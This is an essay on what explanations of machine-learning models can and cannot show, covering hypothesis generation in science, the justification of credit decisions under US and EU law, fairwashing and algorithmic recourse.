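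That is a fair description, but marking conjectures in this way is how a hint raises the hit rate. Ernest Davis also accepts that the network did more in the project's second case, which concerned a 40-year-old conjecture about symmetry. The conjecture is that one can calculate a certain polynomial from a graph, which has over 360,000 nodes in the largest examples. A network learned to predict the polynomial, and attribution showed that it relied unusually often on one type of edge, although its input did not include the edge types. This surprised the mathematicians and led them to a way of splitting the graph into two parts. They proved that one such split always yields the polynomial. They also conjectured that every such split does, and checked this on about three million graphs but did not prove it.

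Newer methods can suggest a formula as well as a list of inputs. *Pre-Strings Lectures on Artificial Intelligence* (Halverson, 2026) describes Kolmogorov–Arnold networks, which learn a separate curve for each connection. People can often replace these curves with standard functions and so turn the whole network into a formula. Testing a conjecture is also getting easier. Halverson notes that in May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved a 1946 conjecture by Paul Erdős, and nine mathematicians verified the result. A mathematician who can give a conjecture to such a system wastes less effort on a bad one, so the quality of the hint matters less than it did in 2021.

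### Faces, chess positions and yeast

The inputs to the knot network were quantities that mathematicians already understood. Pixels are harder to turn into a hypothesis, because a single pixel means nothing. Ludwig and Mullainathan faced this problem in *Machine Learning as a Tool for Hypothesis Generation* (2024), where they studied how American judges decide whom to jail. An algorithm given only defendants' mug shots accounted for up to half of the predictable variation in these decisions. This could be a much smaller share of the total variation, because much of what judges do may be unpredictable from any records.

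A map of important pixels might highlight a defendant's cheeks without showing what about them mattered. Ludwig and Mullainathan instead generated pairs of artificial faces that looked alike but differed in the algorithm's prediction, and asked people to name the difference. Two of the answers were how well-groomed the person looked and how heavy the face was. Other people then rated real mug shots for these features. Judges had jailed defendants rated as well-groomed or heavy-faced less often than other defendants.

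This check is independent of the algorithm, since people made the ratings and judges made the decisions. It supports an association between the two but doesn't show what causes it. A defendant who looks well-groomed may also have a steadier life or a better lawyer, and the judge may be responding to that. In an earlier version of the paper, Ludwig and Mullainathan describe the results as hypotheses and argue that producing them is valuable in itself, in a stage of science they call largely "pre-scientific".

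Lisa Schut and colleagues looked for new ideas in AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself. They searched the network's internal activity for patterns that corresponded to concepts, and kept those that were rare in human play and that another network could learn. They then gave four grandmasters puzzles based on these concepts, and the players solved more puzzles of the same kind after studying AlphaZero's moves.

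Four players are a small sample, and practice may explain part of the improvement. The puzzles counted AlphaZero's move as the correct answer, so the players could have scored higher just by learning to imitate it. This flaw is less serious in chess than it would be in a study of judges, because AlphaZero's results against other strong programs show that its moves are usually good. A test of the concepts themselves would have to measure whether players who learn them win more games.

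In biology, the decisive test of a hypothesis is usually a laboratory experiment. King (2026), in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, describes Adam, a robot that studied yeast genes. Adam represented background knowledge and competing hypotheses as logical statements. It chose experiments to distinguish between the hypotheses, ran them with laboratory equipment, and used the results to update the probability of each hypothesis. According to King, Adam was the first machine to make scientific discoveries through such a cycle.

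Adam's hypotheses came from explicit biological knowledge, not from an explanation of a trained network, so Adam isn't evidence that such explanations make good hints. But it illustrates that any hint must be followed by an explanatory hypothesis and an experiment that could refute it. King contrasts Adam with predictive systems such as AlphaFold2. People give such a system its problem, data and measure of success, and prediction alone does not produce such a hypothesis or experiment.

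### Accurate orbits and five wrong laws

A model can predict extremely well and still be a bad source of hypotheses. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested this with planets, where the right answer has been known since Newton. Kepler had described orbits as ellipses, and Newton explained them by a force that depends on the two masses and the distance r between them:

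F ∝ m₁m₂ / r²

Vafa and colleagues simulated 10 million solar systems with up to ten planets each and recorded the positions of the sun and planets at regular intervals. They trained a 109-million-parameter transformer, the type of network behind modern language models, to predict the next position from the earlier ones. Its predictions on new solar systems were almost perfect, with an R² above 0.9999 (1 would mean no error).

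They then tested whether the model had learned anything like Newton's mechanics. If it had, it should need only a few examples to learn to predict forces. They trained it further on the orbits of our solar system, giving it the true force at 1% of the points, and it predicted the remaining forces poorly.

In a larger test, they trained the model to predict the strength of the force in thousands of simulated systems. To find out what law its predictions followed, they used *symbolic regression*, a computer search for a short formula that fits a set of numbers. They repeated the search on five samples of solar systems and got five different formulas. One of them was

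F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 × m₁))

This formula makes no physical sense because it omits the distance and the mass of the second body. Two of the other four formulas also omit the distance. These errors did not come from the search method, which recovered Newton's law in all five samples when Vafa and colleagues applied it to a simple model given the true masses, positions and velocities.

They conclude that the transformer had learned task-specific rules of thumb instead of one general law. The experiment shows that near-perfect prediction doesn't guarantee a useful hypothesis. It is weaker evidence about what the original model had learned, because the formulas describe the model after further training.

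### Looking for the force inside the network

In *The Observer Effect in World Models*, Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) argue that the further training destroyed the knowledge it was supposed to reveal. They repeated the orbit experiment but left the trained network unchanged, and looked for a weighted sum of one layer's outputs that matched the true force. On 50 test sets with conditions outside the training range, this sum had a correlation of 0.91 with the true force, compared with 0.05 for the retrained network's predictions.

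A weighted sum of the raw inputs reached only 0.45, so much of the force calculation took place in the network. Symbolic regression on the unchanged network's readout also produced a formula containing 1/r², but with an extra term that is not in Newton's law. The retrained network had lost information about speed and distance but kept information about mass. Internò and colleagues attribute this to the retraining data, in which every star had the same mass.

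That plausibly explains the result of the test on our solar system, which has only one sun. It doesn't fully explain the five formulas, because Vafa and colleagues report that the stars in that test varied in mass. Internò and colleagues also found that further training can mislead in the opposite direction, by making networks that failed to learn the dynamics look as if they had succeeded. In a simulated supernova, further training cut such networks' error in predicting energy from 140% to 18%.

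Both groups may be right. Vafa and colleagues had pointed out that researchers can often read many quantities out of a network, but that this doesn't show which ones the network uses. The force could be present inside the transformer without affecting what it learns next.

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) changed the model instead. They traced part of the problem to how Vafa and colleagues had coded positions. Each coordinate fell into one of 7,000 bins, and the network had to learn which bins were neighbours. It never fully did, so it could not measure distances accurately. Liu and colleagues gave their network ordinary coordinates and added random noise during training so that small errors would not build up.

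They also varied how many past positions the network could see. Over a short time step Δt, Newton's mechanics gives the next position as approximately

next = 2 × current − previous + acceleration × Δt²

A network given only the current and previous positions has to compute the acceleration, which is proportional to the force, but one given a hundred positions can instead fit an ellipse and continue along it. The tested networks differed in this way. With two positions, a weighted sum of the network's internal values matched the force with an R² of about 0.999. With a hundred, the R² fell to about 0.9, but the network encoded the shape of the ellipse almost perfectly.

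The network that had learned ellipses predicted orbits better, because a long record makes it less sensitive to noise. A researcher who chose the most accurate model would therefore have picked the one less suited to revealing the force. That model would still have been useful, since ellipses are a real pattern and Kepler's laws helped lead Newton to his own, but it would have suggested a different hypothesis.

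These results don't yet show that such a network could have led anyone to discover gravity. Liu and colleagues limited it to two positions because they knew the form of Newton's equations. All the stars also had the same mass, and if masses varied, two positions would not be enough to work out the acceleration. They acknowledge that one must know what to look for before searching a network. An astronomer before Newton would not have known to look for a force proportional to 1/r².

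### Telling good leads from bad ones

Someone who knew nothing of Newton's work could still have rejected the five formulas, because they contradicted one another. All the samples came from the same kind of simulation, so a law that held in one should have held in the rest. Hancox-Li's advice to look for robust explanations works well here. In the knot project, by contrast, the same three inputs stood out when the researchers retrained the network. This agreement made the inputs worth pursuing, but it took a deliberate search for counterexamples to expose the error in the first conjecture.

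The knot network also had the great advantage that each of its inputs had an exact meaning. Once attribution had picked out λ and μ, mathematicians could combine them and reason about the result. The orbit model received coded positions, but the formulas used masses and distances, which it never received directly. For mug shots, people had to supply the meaning by naming the difference between two faces. Without such a step, an explanation may describe the model accurately but give scientists nothing to test.

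Inputs with clear meanings are not enough by themselves. Postcode and income are clear, but the loan model's postcode term was still easy to misread. The successful cases also had a test whose result did not depend on the explanation. For knots it was a proof, and for judges it was new ratings compared with real decisions. For orbits, comparison with Newton's law exposed the failure. In an unfamiliar field, nobody would have known the true law, and a wrong formula that looked more plausible than a cosine of a cosine might have been accepted for years.

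### Why the explanation cannot confirm its own hypothesis

Citing an explanation as further evidence for a hypothesis it suggested counts the same evidence twice. In the gene example, the ranking raised the chance that a candidate matters from 4% to 30%, and citing the ranking again does not raise it further. Only new evidence can do that, such as a laboratory test, which brought the chance to 87%.

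A chance result is more likely to look real when researchers choose the best of many candidates. Suppose that none of 1,000 genes has any effect and that their importance scores differ only by chance. The highest score will typically lie more than three standard deviations above the average, which would look impressive for a gene picked in advance. That gene will probably pass a test on the records that produced the ranking, but it would most likely look ordinary on new records.

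New data can confirm that an association exists, and a model explanation can help measure it. Testing a causal hypothesis usually requires an experiment, which also reduces what Sullivan calls link uncertainty. Many of the business studies that presented model explanations as facts about the world had not tested the hypotheses those explanations suggested.

Even when a hypothesis is about a model and not about nature, an association may not predict the effect of an intervention. Researchers often break down a language model's internal activity into thousands of features, rank them by how closely they accompany some behaviour, and switch the top ones on or off to control that behaviour. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026) gives an example in which this fails. Switching off the top-ranked feature barely changed the probability that the model would answer "Turkish",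 while switching off the feature ranked 23rd raised it from 0.349 to 0.403, despite changing the model's activity much less. The researchers selected the example after seeing the results, so it does not show how often such rankings are misleading. The problem was not visible in the ranking, and they found it only by intervening.

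## Reasons owed to people affected by a decision

A scientist who doubts a hypothesis suggested by a model can test it, but an applicant who doubts the reason for her refusal usually has only the lender's letter to go on. People often say that organisations should be "accountable" for decisions they make with models, and Hancox-Li notes that the word has more than one meaning. It may mean that a lender reports truthfully how it reached a decision, or that it can show the decision was justified.

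An explanation must describe the model accurately to report truthfully why a decision was made. It justifies the decision only if the reasons it gives are also true of the world. For example, a lender that refuses people with high debts because they are likely to default can justify the refusals only if those people really are likely to default.

Whether a lender reports its reason truthfully is separate from whether its decision is justified. Suppose a software fault doubles every applicant's recorded debt. If the lender refuses someone because of the doubled figure and tells her that debt was the reason, the report may be true although the decision is unjustified. If the lender instead refuses someone because her actual debts make default likely, but tells her that the reason was her short time in her job, the decision may be justified although the report is false.

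### From explanation to justification

Hancox-Li argues that an organisation may have to meet the more demanding standard even if it only meant to report how its model works. His argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. People affected by a decision tend to receive an explanation of it as a justification.
2. People expect justifications to rest on real patterns in the world.
3. When many equally accurate models would yield different explanations, an explanation of one of them does not show that its content reflects a real pattern.
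4. So an explanation of only one such model is inadequate for people who will take it as a justification.

The first premise comes from Brent Mittelstadt, Chris Russell and Sandra Wachter, who observed in 2019 that explaining a decision can serve as an argument for it. Hancox-Li thinks this is especially likely when an organisation denies someone something they want, such as more credit. He makes an exception for experienced data scientists, who know that developers discard many models before choosing one. He calls a single explanation "a form of miseducation" for lay people.

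The premise is plausible, but Hancox-Li offers no experiment to support it. In the credit-limit interviews described earlier, people filled gaps in explanations with plausible guesses, which fits the premise but doesn't test it. Some people also have a narrower purpose, such as an applicant whose letter mentions missed payments when she may know that she never missed one. She needs the letter only to find the error in her records, and a truthful report is enough.

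Hancox-Li's example of the second premise is that people who repaid past loans on time have social and economic circumstances that make them likely to repay again. The premise seems right for decisions based on a forecast, since a lender that refuses someone as too risky ought to be right about the risk. But some justifications do not depend on a forecast. A lender can refuse a 15-year-old because she is a minor, whether or not teenagers default more often than adults.

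Even a real pattern does not always justify a decision. In *Explaining Machine Learning Decisions*, Zerilli (2022) imagines a tool that gives a prisoner a high risk score because he is Hispanic and has a sibling with a conviction for union picketing. Knowing this would be enough for him to challenge the score in court, even if both facts were correlated with reoffending in the records.

The third premise is the most debatable. In the earlier example of financial distress, debt and monthly repayments mattered equally, and a model that used only one of them was almost as accurate as the best. A letter based on one model would cite the applicant's debt, and a letter based on another would cite her repayments. Both reasons would be real. Hancox-Li himself suggests that such explanations may be different views of the same interaction among features, in which case each one is merely one-sided.

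A lender could also justify a refusal without citing any particular feature, for example by saying, "Of past applicants with scores like yours, 28% defaulted." Good models might all support a statement like this, even if their explanations conflict. The statement would not tell the applicant what about her led the lender to expect a default, but it shows that a decision can rest on a real pattern even when the reasons given for it do not.

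The argument therefore supports a more limited conclusion than Hancox-Li's. A lender with evidence from only one model can write "Our model counted your debt against you", but it needs further evidence to write "Your debt makes you likely to default". Careful wording takes almost no effort, but it may not help much if people read both sentences as justifications.

Hancox-Li also gives an argument that does not depend on real patterns. If he asked for an explanation and received only one, with no hint that perhaps a hundred others would have served as well, he would feel that someone was withholding crucial information. He would be right only if explanations of models that nobody used would have served as well.

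### The actual basis and no more

One can object that a person is owed only the actual basis of the decision, because the rejected models did not decide anything. If a judge convicts someone because of fingerprints, the judge should give that as the reason, even if a witness's testimony would have led to the same verdict. Knowing the actual basis lets an applicant correct her records and helps a regulator look for forbidden factors. Mentioning other models could even give the lender an excuse. A lender that refused someone because of her postcode might point out that a model based on debt would have refused her too.

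This objection is convincing about truthful reporting, but it does not settle whether the decision's actual basis was a good one. In *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines* (2018), Andrew Selbst and Solon Barocas distinguished *inscrutable* models, whose rules people cannot grasp, from *nonintuitive* models, where people cannot see why the rules are what they are. Stating the rules makes a model less inscrutable, but people then tend to judge the rules by intuition, so they accept debt as a reason because it sounds sensible. Developers often value machine learning for finding relationships that nobody expected, and intuition is a poor guide to those.

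Selbst and Barocas concluded that someone who asks why a model uses a particular rule needs an explanation of how people developed the model, as well as of the model itself. For the loan formula, the developers' notes might show that nobody had collected data on rents. That would help a reviewer understand why northern postcodes raise the score.

Zerilli sets a lower standard. He argues that people can often judge whether an automated decision is justified from a brief explanation that lets them predict the system's behaviour. The explanation need not be complete, or even follow the way the system computes its output. When a council bans tall buildings, for example, it gives the two or three considerations that persuaded most of its members, and it isn't expected to describe what happened in their brains. Since a model takes the place of a human decision-maker, Zerilli thinks the same kind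 of explanation should normally be good enough.

He builds on another of Dennett's ideas, the *intentional stance*, which means predicting what something will do by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. For example, one network distinguished wolves from huskies by whether there was snow in the picture, so it can be described as "believing" that snow indicates a wolf. This short description predicts the network's answers and immediately shows that they are unjustified. Even a complicated system can have a short description of this kind. Researchers could predict the results of one criminal-risk tool with 137 variables from just two, a person's age and number of previous convictions.

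Zerilli's standard for prediction is that an explanation of a model should be at least as accurate as the explanations people give of their own decisions. This standard is hard to apply because, as he concedes, it may be impossible to measure how faithfully people's stated reasons reflect their motives.

His standard also allows some explanations that describe the model incorrectly. Suppose a recidivism model uses criminal history and age, which are correlated with race, but does not use race itself. Zerilli grants that an explanation citing race would be somewhat misleading, but considers it valuable if it predicts the scores accurately. It could alert a defendant to a racial pattern in the scores, but it would also mislead her lawyer about the model's inputs.

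Zerilli makes an exception for cases where a system relies on a correlation that seems to make no sense and that nobody can explain. Even a detailed account of the system may leave a reviewer unable to tell whether a decision was justified. So a brief explanation is enough only for readers who already know the relevant facts about the world. Anyone can see that snow is a bad reason to classify an animal as a wolf, but few applicants could tell whether postcode is a good reason to refuse a loan.

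### The factors actually scored

US law requires a lender's reasons for refusing credit to be true to the model behind the decision. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, a lender that refuses an applicant must give specific reasons or say that the applicant can request them. According to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's official commentary on the regulation, *Comment for 1002.9*, the reasons must "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". The lender may not leave out any factor that was a principal reason, though the commentary notes that more than four reasons are unlikely to help.

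The lender does not have to say how or why a factor counted against the applicant. It can give "length of residence" as a reason without adding that hers was too short. If the age of her car counted against her, the lender must name that too, even if she cannot see what it has to do with repaying a loan. She then learns the reason but not whether it is a good one, which is close to the case in which Zerilli considers an explanation insufficient for judging a decision.

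Accurate reasons can still differ, because the commentary allows more than one way to select them. A lender may compare the applicant's points for each factor with the average among all applicants, or with the average among those who only just passed. The refused applicant in the loan example earns $40,000, owes $20,000 and lives in the north. Comparing her with the average applicant gave the credits in the first column of numbers below. If those who only just passed earn $45,000 and owe $20,000 on average, and half of them live in the north, their average score is 0.24.

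| Factor | Risk added, compared with all applicants | Risk added, compared with those who only just passed |
|---|---|---|
| Income | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| Debt | 0.05 | 0 |
| Postcode | 0.045 | 0.03 |

Debt is the main reason under the first method, but the second leaves it out and ranks postcode first. Both columns describe the formula correctly. The first compares the applicant with a typical applicant, and the second compares her with people who narrowly got a loan. A lender that would rather not give postcode as the main reason can lawfully use the first method.

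The reasons must also be precise. An appendix to Regulation B, reproduced on the website CustomsMobile, gives the example of a lender that considers references from banks but ignores those from finance companies. The lender should write "insufficient bank references", not "insufficient credit references", even if the latter is the closest option on the sample form.

Stating exactly which factors a model used can conflict with describing the real relationships in the data. When debt and repayments are nearly interchangeable in the data, "your debts and repayments" describes the source of the risk better than "your debts" does. But if the lender's model used only debt, the letter explaining the decision must not present repayments as a factor.

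The rule on notices does not require the factors to be good predictors of default. Regulation B does require evidence about the world when a credit-scoring system uses an applicant's age as a predictor, because the system must then be statistically sound. The lender does not have to include that evidence in the applicant's letter.

### The regulator's withdrawn guidance

A lender that uses a complex model may be unable to identify the factors that mattered in a decision. ABA Banking Journal's *CFPB to lenders* (2022) reported on a CFPB circular under which lenders may not use complex algorithms if this leaves them unable to give specific and accurate reasons. The CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023–03* (2024) covered how lenders that use AI should treat the bureau's sample forms.

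Neither circular is in force. The CFPB withdrew both on May 12, 2025, according to its *Withdrawn Guidance*. They were among 67 documents it withdrew that day, and the SBA Office of Advocacy's *CFPB Withdraws 67 Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions* describes the withdrawal as not necessarily final. The National Consumer Law Center (NCLC) points out that the bureau did not question the documents' content in its notice. The bureau's policy at the time was not to issue guidance.

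The regulation itself still requires accurate reasons. The bureau amended it in April 2026, effective July 21, but none of the three changes listed in Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* concerns the notice of reasons. A lender that uses a neural network must therefore still name the factors the network actually scored.

The bureau may also have issued new guidance. Liput (2026), in *CFPB Issues AI Underwriting Guidance On Adverse Action Notices*, writes that it issued Circular 2026-03 on May 5, 2026, under which lenders must give specific reasons even when a model is "uninterpretable". Liput heads a company that sells risk-management services. His description resembles the withdrawn 2022 circular so closely that the claim can't be considered confirmed without a document from the bureau.

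Accurate notices do not reveal every problem. PYMNTS's *Fed's AI Warning Puts Banks' Credit Denials Under Scrutiny* (2026) reports a November 2026 warning from the Federal Reserve that rent and employment records can act as proxies for unfair lending practices. A letter that gives "rental history" as a reason may accurately describe the model's decision, but the applicant cannot tell from it whether her rental history indicates a risk of default or stands in for something the lender may not consider, such as her race.

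### Two rights in European law

The European Union's data protection law, the GDPR, gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions. The EU Court of Justice interpreted this right on February 27, 2025, in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22). A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet rated her creditworthiness as insufficient.

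The Court held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her personal data to reach the result. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough, because she could not be expected to understand them. It might be enough to tell her how far different personal data would have led to a different result. If the company claims that the information is a trade secret, it must give the information to the authority or court, which then weighs the interests on both sides.

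This standard requires an explanation to be both true to the model and understandable. The Court did not require the company to show that the data it relied on really indicate who will pay a phone bill, although it tied the right to people's ability to challenge automated decisions, which could seem to call for such a justification. A customer who learns that a different address would have changed the result can dispute the use of her address, but she would have to find her own evidence that it is irrelevant.

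Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a right to an explanation. It covers decisions that an organisation bases on the output of certain high-risk systems, including those that assess people's creditworthiness, if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects. People who consider that such a decision harms their health, safety or fundamental rights can ask for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision. The right applies only where other EU law does not already provide it. It can therefore matter most when a person makes the final decision with a system's help, since the GDPR's right is aimed at decisions made by automated means alone.

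Article 86 was due to apply from August 2, 2026. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amendment, the Digital Omnibus, had postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems to December 2, 2027 for listed uses such as credit scoring, and to August 2, 2028 for other high-risk systems. Article 86 is in a separate section on remedies, so the postponement does not by itself determine when people can claim an explanation.

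| Rule | What the person must learn | Truth to the model | Truth to the world |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulation B | The main factors actually considered or scored | Required | Not required |
| GDPR, after C-203/22 | The procedure and principles actually applied to her data | Required, in a form she can understand | Not required |
| AI Act, Article 86 | The system's role and the main elements of the decision | Required for the system's role | Not expressly required |

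None of these rules gives people a right to proof that the stated reasons reflect real patterns. Lawmakers have instead set requirements for the system itself. The AI Act, for example, separately requires high-risk systems to have suitable training data and an appropriate level of accuracy. This makes some sense because a regulator can examine a validation study more easily than a refused applicant can. However, the letter explaining the refusal may be lawful and accurate about the model even if nobody has done a proper validation study.

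### Choosing the most acceptable explanation

An organisation that can choose among explanations has a reason to prefer the one that causes it the least trouble. Hancox-Li calls this a *moral hazard*, a situation that tempts someone to act badly because the harm will fall on others. If many models are equally accurate, a lender might pick one in which race and gender seem unimportant, even though they seem important in the others.

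Post-hoc explanations create a similar temptation, because a lender can keep its model and choose among descriptions of it. Researchers call this choice *fairwashing* when it makes an unfair model look fair. Hancox-Li describes an experiment by Ulrich Aïvodji and colleagues (2019), who generated many short lists of if-then rules that approximated an unfair black-box model and kept the lists that appeared fairer. An organisation could present any of these lists as the explanation of its model.

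Himabindu Lakkaraju and Osbert Bastani (2019) tested whether such explanations influence people. They used a black-box model that predicted whether to release defendants on bail. In a survey, participants considered race and gender inappropriate factors for this decision. The researchers then produced three kinds of explanation of the model. The first cited both inappropriate and acceptable factors, the second only acceptable factors, and the third only neutral ones. According to Hancox-Li, participants found the second and third kinds much more acceptable, although all the explanations matched the model's predictions about equally well.

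This result is a problem for Zerilli's view because short explanations that predict the model's outputs equally well also meet his two conditions equally well, even if some hide the factors people object to. Zerilli says we can assume good faith because such systems are too simple to have deceptive motives. That may be true of a bail model, but the organisation that selects the explanation can have such motives.

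A little arithmetic shows how much unfairness a seemingly accurate explanation can hide. Suppose a lender has 1,000 applicants, of whom 250 live in the north. Its model refuses 40% of northerners (100 people) and 20% of southerners (150 people). A surrogate that copies the model but approves 50 of the refused northerners would refuse 20% in both halves of the city. It would still agree with the model in 950 of 1,000 cases. In general, the highest agreement possible for a surrogate that hides the whole gap is

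agreement = 1 − (smaller group's share × gap in refusal rates)

which here is 1 − 0.25 × 0.20 = 0.95. If northerners were only 10% of applicants, the agreement could be 98%. A readable list of rules has less freedom than this, because it cannot pick out people one by one, so the formula gives an upper limit.

Checking each group separately would expose the surrogate in this example. It agrees with the model for every southerner but for only 80% of northerners, and all its errors are in the same direction. In *Washing the Unwashable* (2022), Ali Shahin Shamsabadi and colleagues proposed a way to detect fairwashing from such differences between groups, and found that the differences were significantly larger for deliberately fairwashed explanations than for honest ones.

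In *Characterizing the Risk of Fairwashing* (2021), Aïvodji and colleagues showed that a fairwashed explanation can also fit later decisions about people it was not designed for, and that the technique can transfer from one black-box model to another. They suggested measuring the risk by computing how widely the apparent unfairness varies among explanations that closely match a model. If it varies a lot, an organisation has more room to choose a flattering explanation. But computing this range or comparing groups requires access to many of the model's decisions, so an applicant who has only their own decision letter cannot do either.

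Requiring letters to be true to the model limits this kind of fairwashing, because a letter that omits a principal factor violates Regulation B. The requirement does not help when the lender chooses a model because of the explanations it produces. Suppose a lender has two models that make the same decision about every applicant, one using postcode and the other using a combination of features that stands in for postcode. Switching to the second would not change who gets a loan, but the letters would no longer mention postcode and would still be accurate. Hancox-Li notes that an experienced data scientist might suspect such a proxy, while most other readers would not.

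Choosing among equally accurate models can also do good, because some may treat groups more equally than others, as Jain, Wang and colleagues (2025) explain in *Allocation Multiplicity*. Under the US doctrine of disparate impact, an organisation can face liability for a discriminatory model if a less discriminatory one would serve the same purpose, which gives it a reason to search for one. However, the 2026 amendment described by Cooley expressly removed this doctrine from Regulation B. Lenders therefore have less legal reason under that regulation to look for a model with fairer results, but they must still send letters, which gives them a reason to look for one that yields more comfortable explanations.

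An auditor can compare the chosen model's decisions with those of the rejected models to tell an improvement from a cosmetic change. If the refusal rates of different groups hardly differ between the models but the stated reasons differ a lot, the choice of model mainly affected the explanation.

### Telling people about the rejected models

Hancox-Li suggests giving people a summary of the alternatives, such as the range of a feature's importance across all good models. An applicant might read that some equally good models rely heavily on her debt and others on her repayments. This would be less one-sided than naming only debt, but it would make the letter harder to understand, and she might not know which reason led to her refusal. A lender would at least have to distinguish the basis of its decision from the alternatives.

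Some evidence suggests that giving people more explanations does not reassure them. Lakkaraju and Bastani built a tool that let participants explore different explanations of a model, and Hancox-Li reports that most users did not trust it. Distrust may be the right response to a model that supports conflicting explanations, so this result does not show that the tool failed. The aim of disclosure is to inform people, whether or not they then trust the lender.

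Hancox-Li's discussion assumes that the rejected models would probably have reached the same result. Often they would not. Ganesh and colleagues report that 35% of the papers in their review deal with equally good models that make conflicting predictions. Take an applicant whose debt is 1.2 standard deviations above average and whose repayments are 0.9 above. The models described earlier gave debt a weight of a and repayments a weight of 1 − a, so her distress score is

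1.2a + 0.9(1 − a) = 0.9 + 0.3a

All values of a from 0 to 1 give models within 5% of the lowest error. If the lender refuses everyone above 1.0, she gets the loan whenever a is below one third. About a third of these models, taken at evenly spaced values of a, would have approved her. She would probably find this more useful than a second opinion on whether debt or repayments mattered more.

Even so, the refusal was not necessarily wrong. Jain and colleagues reject the common view that using a single model from such a set is arbitrary. Following the philosophers Kathleen Creel and Deborah Hellman, they call a model arbitrary only if it does not serve the decision-maker's purposes, and every model in the set serves those purposes. But they agree that using one model can be unfair for other reasons. For example, if every lender in the city adopts the same model, they will all refuse the same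 people.

The remedies they discuss change the decision as well as the explanation. A lender could pick a model at random from the set. For applicants on whom the models disagree, it could instead use a weighted lottery or refer them to a loan officer. The CFPB's commentary already covers a similar case, where a person reviews an application whose score falls into a grey band. If the reviewer denies the application, the reasons given must come from both the score and the review.

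Disclosure can also give a false impression of completeness. Nobody can list all the good models of a complex kind, so a lender can only report on the ones it trained. Jain and colleagues give an example in which ten people apply for five places and six of them are qualified. There are 15 ways to choose four of the qualified people and four ways to choose one of the others, which makes 60 equally good selections. Two models would produce at most two of them. In a case study of healthcare programmes, sampled models missed many equally useful selections that would have been less discriminatory.

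Jain and colleagues also warn that biases in the features and the training data can lead every good model to classify some qualified people as risky. A letter stating that all hundred of the lender's models rejected the applicant could therefore sound more conclusive than it is.

A record of the rejected models would be more useful to a regulator than to most applicants. The regulator could rerun the models, compare their decisions by group and ask why the lender preferred one of them. Selbst and Barocas recommend a similar account of a model's development. The record would have to include models the lender abandoned early, since the lender could otherwise submit only those whose explanations it liked.

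## Advice on what to change: the score or the outcome

An applicant who knows why a lender refused her a loan will usually want to know what to do next. Researchers use *recourse* to mean advice on what to change to get a better decision. The simplest kind is a counterfactual explanation, such as telling the applicant that she would have got the loan with less debt.

Recourse can aim at *acceptance*, which means that the model's decision changes, or at *improvement*, which means that the outcome itself changes, so that she really becomes likely to repay. König, Freiesleben and Grosse-Wentrup (2022), in *Improvement-Focused Causal Recourse (ICR)*, treat both as probabilities. In slightly simplified notation, they are

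acceptance = P(Ŷ = 1 after the action | x, do(a))

improvement = P(Y = 1 after the action | x, do(a))

Here x is the person's present features, do(a) means carrying out action a in the world, Ŷ is the model's decision, and Y is the true outcome. For both Ŷ and Y, 1 is the favourable value.

### Three ways to change a postcode

Suppose the refused applicant lives in the city where northern jobs pay $30,000 more but higher northern rents use up the difference. She learns that a southern postcode would have lowered her score from 0.28 to 0.22, and she moves south.

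She could give her sister's southern address on the form. Her score would fall to 0.22 and she would get the loan, but her rent and wages, and so her risk of default, would stay the same. Changing the score without changing the outcome is called *gaming* the model. She could also move south and keep her northern job. Her score would again be 0.22, but her risk would fall too, because she would pay less rent. Or she could move south and take a job there that pays $30,000 less. Her score would then be 0.20 − 0.02 + 0.10 = 0.28, and the lender would refuse her again. The explanation is true to the model in all three cases, but she cannot tell from it which case she is in.

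König, Freiesleben and Grosse-Wentrup give a medical example with invented numbers. A hospital wants to keep out visitors who have Covid. Half of the visitors are vaccinated, 91% of the vaccinated and 9% of the unvaccinated are free of Covid, and symptoms match infection status 95% of the time. A model trained on 2,000 simulated visitors lets in everyone without symptoms and nobody else. The advice that takes the least effort to follow is to hide symptoms with cough drops rather than get vaccinated. Everyone who follows it gets in, but only 5% of them are free of Covid, the same 5% as before. For these visitors, the model's accuracy drops from about 95% to about 5%.

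### How features affect one another

Even someone who cares only about acceptance needs some causal knowledge, as Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020), in *Algorithmic Recourse*, argued. In their example, a bank grants a loan if

salary + 5 × account balance ≥ $225,000

Suppose a model approves applicants whose salary plus five times their balance is at least $225,000. An applicant with a salary of $75,000 and a balance of $25,000 has a total of $200,000. According to a counterfactual explanation, he could qualify by raising his salary to $100,000 or his balance to $30,000. But if people save 30% of their salary, a raise to $85,000 would also add $3,000 to his balance. His total would then be 85,000 + 5 × 28,000 = $225,000, so he could qualify with a raise of about 13% instead of 33%.

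Ignoring such effects can also produce advice that fails. Advice based on a model of rice yields might be to move a paddy uphill, where cooler air could cancel the benefit. Karimi and colleagues prove that changing only the features named in a counterfactual explanation can be relied on in general only if those features do not affect any others. Holding the other features constant may be difficult or impossible. Karimi and colleagues therefore propose *causal recourse*, which looks for the action that takes the least effort and leads to acceptance after its effects on other features are taken into account.

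Causal recourse would still recommend cough drops to the hospital visitor. It correctly predicts their effect on her symptoms and the model's decision, but its causal model leaves out the target, which is whether she has Covid. König, Freiesleben and Grosse-Wentrup add the target to the causal model and look for the easiest action that makes a good outcome likely. The action must change a cause of the target, such as vaccination, because changing a symptom has no effect on the disease.

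They compared the methods in simulations, including one about hiring programmers. In that simulation, experience and a degree made people more skilled, and skilled people had more impressive profiles on GitHub, a website where programmers share code. The table shows what happened to simulated applicants who followed the advice. The causal methods were set to a 95% chance of success for each individual.

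| Advice | Became skilled | Original model accepted | Similar model accepted | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual explanation | 0% | 100% | 76% | 1.34 |
| Causal recourse | 0% | 100% | 66% | 0.11 |
| Improvement-focused recourse | 98% | 98% | 98% | 11.23 |

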